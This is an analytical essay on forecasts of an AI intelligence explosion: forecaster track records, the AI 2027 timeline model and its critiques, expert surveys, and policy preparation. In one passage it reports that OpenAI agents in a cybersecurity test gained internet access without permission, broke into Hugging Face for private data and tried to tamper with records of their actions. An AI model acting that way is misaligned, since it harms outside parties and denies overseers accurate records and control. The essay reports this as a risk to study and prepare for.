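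Company leaders have tended to predict AI advances too early. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a failure, though by August 2026 Claude was writing most of the code at his company. The site has settled only five predictions, which it chose for how loudly they were made. Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

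Claims about what AI could not do have held up worse. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent success in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In 2024, François Chollet revised his view of AI's abilities.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) makes a more detailed sceptical case. It states that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement without human help, which is still true. It also argues that returns are diminishing, because the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already near the maximum score, so their gains had to shrink. A model that goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95% halves its errors both times, although the second gain is only half as large. On FrontierMath, a much harder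 test, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

### What forecasting tournaments found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to what AI later achieved.

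| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a low probability is not necessarily a mistake. If these four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures at about 1 in 500. But better language models raised all the scores together, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four.

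General pessimism about technology does not explain that mistake, because the same people expected too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Later forecasts were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd's own forecasts for the panel were higher than most, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027.

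People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for two research benchmarks were almost exactly right. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

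This record is a good reason to expect AI to pass a particular test sooner than the typical forecaster thinks. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because fast but steady progress would have produced the same errors. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Among Epoch AI's volunteers, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them earlier.

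### How *AI 2027* derives its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast with a date. In its month-by-month scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but most of them thought a later date more likely than not. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and each later year 5%. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not reach 50% until the end of 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the authors says the scenario's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

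A computer simulation supports the dates. It estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two methods works as follows:

1. It starts from METR's time horizon for 80% reliability, which was 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. It assumes that this horizon doubles in 4.5 months at first. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that later doublings take equally long, and another 40% that each takes 10% less time than the one before.
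3. It finds when the horizon reaches the level of a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland set this level at ten years of human work, and a second forecaster set it at a month and a half.
4. It adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, then shortens the total because AI will speed up research along the way.

The simulation repeats this many times with different values to produce a range of dates.

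A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The most serious criticism concerns the shrinking doubling times. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The next table shows how long AI would take to reach different levels from a time horizon of 15 minutes, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out step 4.

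| Level required | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

In the last column, raising the requirement from ten years of work to a million years delays the result by only seven months. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date, with a median of 2035. The forecasters also allowed no uncertainty in the 10% figure, though Lifland later changed this.

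Titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fit almost equally well, so the data are not enough to tell which is right. One curve predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters' preferred method was supposed to start with results from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. But their code used dates they had entered themselves instead of the curve. Lifland said the curve had "informed" those dates.

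The AI 2027 forecasters replied that their model was flawed but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let other people find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the criticism but defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that the critic titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

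Even so, the criticism shows that the 2027 date depended heavily on the forecasters' judgement, and that the simulation made it look more data-driven than it was. This does not show that the date was wrong. The forecast deserves the weight of a well-informed opinion, which can be judged partly by the forecasters' record.

### The authors' record and revisions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction. At 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than during 2027. They raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

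They also admitted an error in a graph they had used to present the forecast. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. The graph therefore made the model look less accurate than it was.

These grades cover only the scenario's predictions for the period before the intelligence explosion. Its boldest claim, that AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year, has not yet been tested.

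Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed a lot. At the start of 2026, his median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved his median to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI programming had improved faster than they expected. By August, his median was November 2027.

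Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, but the size of these revisions shows how little the evidence constrains the date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's median date for an automated coder was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's, and he left a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The three also accepted that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and that disagreements about the shape of the curve can lead to "vastly different predictions".

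The latest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

Even in the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%. They concluded that the model had been too cautious. That is reasonable, but such a surprising result is also a reason to check the measurement. If the figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's effect would be only about 1.24 instead of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

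### What do AI researchers expect?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A risk can be severe and urgent at a probability of 10%, so they may not have thought explosive growth was likely. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement in AI, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. A shortage of compute came up in 11 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected that having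 the ideas would be harder for AI.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved false. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. Academics have incentives too, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

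The study is useful for understanding people's reasons but not for estimating how common each view is. Only 14% of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations.

A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, much later than the company researchers might suggest. Its demanding definition required a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human work. The survey closed on 11 May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR's report on Anthropic. AI researchers had earlier forecast a breakthrough in mathematics for 2054, which is a further reason not to rely heavily on the 2050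 date.

### Why two well-informed people disagree

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel summarised their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. (Erdil's own words were "10-20%" over the next three years.)

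Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly about a software-only explosion. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that research on a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating itself for so long. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is compatible with a 20% chance of a much earlier explosion.

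The gap between 20% and 50% is smaller than it looks. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4 and a 50% chance means even odds, so Erdil would move from 20% to 50% on seeing evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that is not. Both forecasters already think the chance is high enough for governments to need a plan.

Other forecasters fall between them or close to Kokotajlo. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

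Earlier in 2026, Patel himself would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides the progress in mathematics, he cited Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. He also noted that OpenAI's heaviest users of AI had increased their spending on coding agents over the summer from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. The spending figure measures how much researchers use AI rather than how much they discover with it.

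These changes of mind are not independent. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as their biggest reason, and Patel relied on it too. Patel also thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay. If METR's estimate is wrong, several forecasts will be wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

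### What can motives show?

Some critics explain forecasts of superintelligence by the motives of the people who make or promote them. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligence reflects how capitalism works. He wrote that technology billionaires have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", imagining a machine that will stop at nothing to reach its goal because that is how they run their companies.

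Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argued that anyone can find such resemblances anywhere. For example, a critic could say that physicists imagined stars that suck in everything around them because Einstein and other star physicists drew resources away from the humanities, but black holes still exist. He also pointed out that the fear did not start in Silicon Valley. Nick Bostrom developed it at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was not then part of the technology industry.

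Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point and that Chiang was mainly criticising capitalism. On that reading, the essay is hardly an argument against superintelligence. Chiang may well be right about why the idea appeals to some billionaires, but his explanation concerns how people expect a superintelligence to behave and has no bearing on whether AI research can accelerate itself.

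El Louadi, drawing on the technology critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the power a few companies already hold and helps to justify an investment bubble. El Louadi adds that it lets those companies present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe.

Companies can gain from such forecasts, but this motive does not predict people's views very well. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil works for an AI company yet gives the lower probability. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want the whole industry to pause, which would cost the companies a great deal. They have a different incentive, since a dramatic scenario attracts attention, and nearly a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. Scepticism can also win readers and professional respect.

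Motives matter most when people have to take a claim on trust. Suppose a company would announce a speed-up nine times out of ten if it had achieved one, and six times out of ten if it had not. Someone who gave the speed-up a 50% chance before the announcement should raise that estimate only to 60% afterwards. A report from an outside evaluator who would rarely report a speed-up that had not happened is much stronger evidence.

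Readers don't need to trust the person making an argument if they can check it themselves. Titotal's sum of 45 months is correct regardless of titotal's opinion of *AI 2027*, and a Lean proof is valid regardless of who profits from it. A motive is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that a forecast is false.

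## Does it matter whether the change is sudden?

Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's articles, reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether companies should slow down or pause to prevent one. He has come to think this may be the wrong way to approach AI safety.

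People call the proposed slowdown "pacing the frontier". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a 2026 blog post, discusses a letter that asked for preparations in case such a slowdown became necessary.

### How far steady progress would go

Chan and colleagues' projection shows why the explosion might matter less than people assume. Nine doublings of training efficiency would take 17 months in their explosion and 40 months at the present pace, which would reach the same level by the spring of 2030. A government unprepared for such systems would have a serious problem in either case.

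However, Smith cites work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. If spending stopped growing, progress would probably slow.

If steady progress continues, a policy that only prevents an explosion is not enough. For example, a pause set to begin when research accelerated would never begin if AI reached the same level gradually. Rules that depend on what a system can do would apply in both cases.

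### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that even a sudden jump in AI's abilities would change the world slowly. They set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which separates four stages:

- invention, the development of new AI methods;
- innovation, the development of products that use them;
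- adoption, a person's or company's decision to use a product;
- diffusion, the spread of that use through society.

The later stages depend on how fast people and organisations can change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines, reorganised the work and trained people differently.

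Safety concerns also slow adoption. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Its failure became clear only when hospitals used it, and faster research into AI methods does not make such trials much quicker.

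Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast, because they think the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. They also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can limit the power of a very capable system by giving it access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and building in automatic shutdowns.

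Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they do not use the word to mean unimportant. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean predictable either.

### Where slow adoption offers less protection

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, published a reply titled *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it (making it act as its developers intend).

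AI companies have adopted their own technology quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. An intelligence explosion needs fast adoption only inside such companies, so the slow electrification of factories is a poor guide to whether one will occur.

Development can also cause harm before anyone releases a product. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident counts against the claim that risks arise mainly from deployment, but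 it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about limiting access, because better isolation might have prevented the break-in.

Their preferred defence against misuse is to strengthen the systems that attackers target, and they point out that AI can help defenders find weaknesses first. But if hospitals take years to adopt new software, they may also take years to adopt better security, while attackers don't need a hospital's approval to use a new model.

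### What Narayanan said in 2026

After *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion. In September 2026, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was leading by warning against equating the automation of tasks with the automation of a whole process or with faster progress.

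His example was software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same pattern in AI research, with AI taking over any task people can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks.

Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to check what AI systems are doing. He thinks "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI develops AI without people, could disrupt this. He therefore considers closed loops a better target for regulation than how much compute a company uses.

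The two statements are compatible, since slow diffusion is about the effect on the economy and the later worry is about control. But the second makes development itself a legitimate target for regulation, which brings Narayanan closer to people who fear an intelligence explosion. OpenAI has also said, in a post he quotes, that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

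### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) looks for a position between the two sides. He divides the forecast into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research and greatly accelerate it, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each claim is about both the direction of change and its speed and scale.

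Williams is sympathetic to what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do anything a human mind can. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower than forecast, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual. He considers none of these arguments decisive, so he wants the chance that the forecasters are right to "weigh heavily on collective decision making".

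His description fits Erdil, who expects full automation but probably much later than Kokotajlo does. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor less well. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they call superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They doubt that AI will become more intelligent than people using AI. They also predict that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their interests. If those predictions are right, the forecasters are partly wrong about the direction as well.

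Agreeing on the direction of change also doesn't settle how to prepare for it. Two engineers may agree that a river will rise, but if one expects ten centimetres over a month and the other expects three metres overnight, they will give the town very different advice.

### Why speed could matter

Some defences involve physical work that AI cannot speed up much. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might help people design both faster, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they might accelerate together.

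Human oversight could fall behind in a similar way. Suppose a major advance in AI now arrives every six months and a team needs two months to study each new system. If progress became ten times as fast, such an advance would arrive about every 18 days, and three more would appear before the team had finished studying the first. AI could help with the checking, but Chan and colleagues say using it reliably for oversight is still an unsolved problem. They add that as people do less of the research, people may lose the expertise to notice what has gone wrong. A system with the wrong goals could then pass them on to its successors.

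Speed also affects the balance of power. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If both are advancing ten times as fast as today, that lead is worth 30 months of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues worry that a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this.

A lead in AI software does not automatically give a military lead, because weapons still need factories and armies need training. Rivals may also copy new methods quickly. But slow diffusion does not fully answer the worry that a short lead could become dangerous, particularly since Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for this to happen, because they need few new factories.

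MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a much broader acceleration, in which AI research drives a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect it to bring a rapid series of "grand challenges", including new weapons, attempts by small groups to seize power, and decisions about whether digital beings have rights. They argue that people can't just align the first superintelligence and leave everything else to it, because some challenges will arrive before it does and some solutions have to start earlier. For example, countries may agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards.

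### Ten years of progress in one, three or ten years

Suppose a government wants independent inspectors to examine powerful AI systems before companies use them for their own research, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Passing the law takes 18 months, and hiring and training the inspectors takes another year. The table shows how many years of progress, at today's pace, would occur during those two and a half years.

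| Time taken by ten years of AI progress | Progress before the law passes | Progress before inspections begin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Three years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| One year | All ten years | All ten years |

If the progress takes ten years, the government can legislate in the usual way. Inspectors will face systems somewhat better than those lawmakers had in mind, and parliament can correct the law after seeing how the first inspections go.

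If the change takes three years, the government should start hiring inspectors before the law passes and let the regulator update technical rules without new legislation. It may have time to correct one serious mistake, but probably not several.

If the change takes one year, a law proposed at the start will come too late. The government could use only what it had already prepared, such as trained inspectors and a law in force that imposes stricter rules once AI research accelerates past a set level. Chan and colleagues also propose giving authorities a way to pause particular AI research jobs in data centres.

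Chan and colleagues also propose a "speed limit on capabilities growth". A limit of two years' worth of progress per year would stretch the one-year case to five years, long enough for the inspectors to start work halfway through. It would also delay medical and other benefits, and it would need a reliable measure of progress. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such controls to slow every company except a favoured one. Countries would also need ways to check that their rivals were obeying the same limit.

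In the one-year case, defences against attackers and rules for AI companies' own research are urgent, but detailed rules for medical AI can wait if hospitals still take years to adopt new systems.

### How much preparation does a small chance justify?

Thorstad concludes that the evidence is too weak to justify moving charitable money away from global health. This is a good reason to be careful with money that would otherwise save lives, but it doesn't justify making no preparations at all.

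Suppose training the inspectors in advance costs $100 million and is useful only if progress is sudden. If the chance of that is 5%, the training is worth its cost if it would prevent an average of at least $2 billion of damage in the sudden case. At a 1% chance, it would have to prevent $10 billion, and at Erdil's 20%, only $500 million. A serious pandemic or cyberattack could cost far more than any of these amounts, although the inspectors would have to prevent a good part of the damage.

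Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of millions of earlier accidents, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of a policy are uncertain too. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might prevent misuse, for example, but it would also concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

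This objection is strong against expensive or restrictive measures, where the right decision may depend on whether the chance is 1% or 20%. It is weaker against cheap measures that are useful however fast AI advances. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Chan and colleagues likewise want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing and how fast their models are improving.

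The two sides disagree more about measures that are hard to reverse, such as the open release of AI models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open release, which would spread power more widely, but they accept that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. People who worry about an explosion do not always favour centralisation, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many countries and organisations to keep access to the best AI, and want data centres and chip production spread across democracies.

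Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter. Astronomers could reasonably wait for those measurements because the possible collision was seven years away. With AI, researchers might not learn whether the risk is real until progress accelerates, and if ten years of progress then took only one, there would be little time left to prepare.
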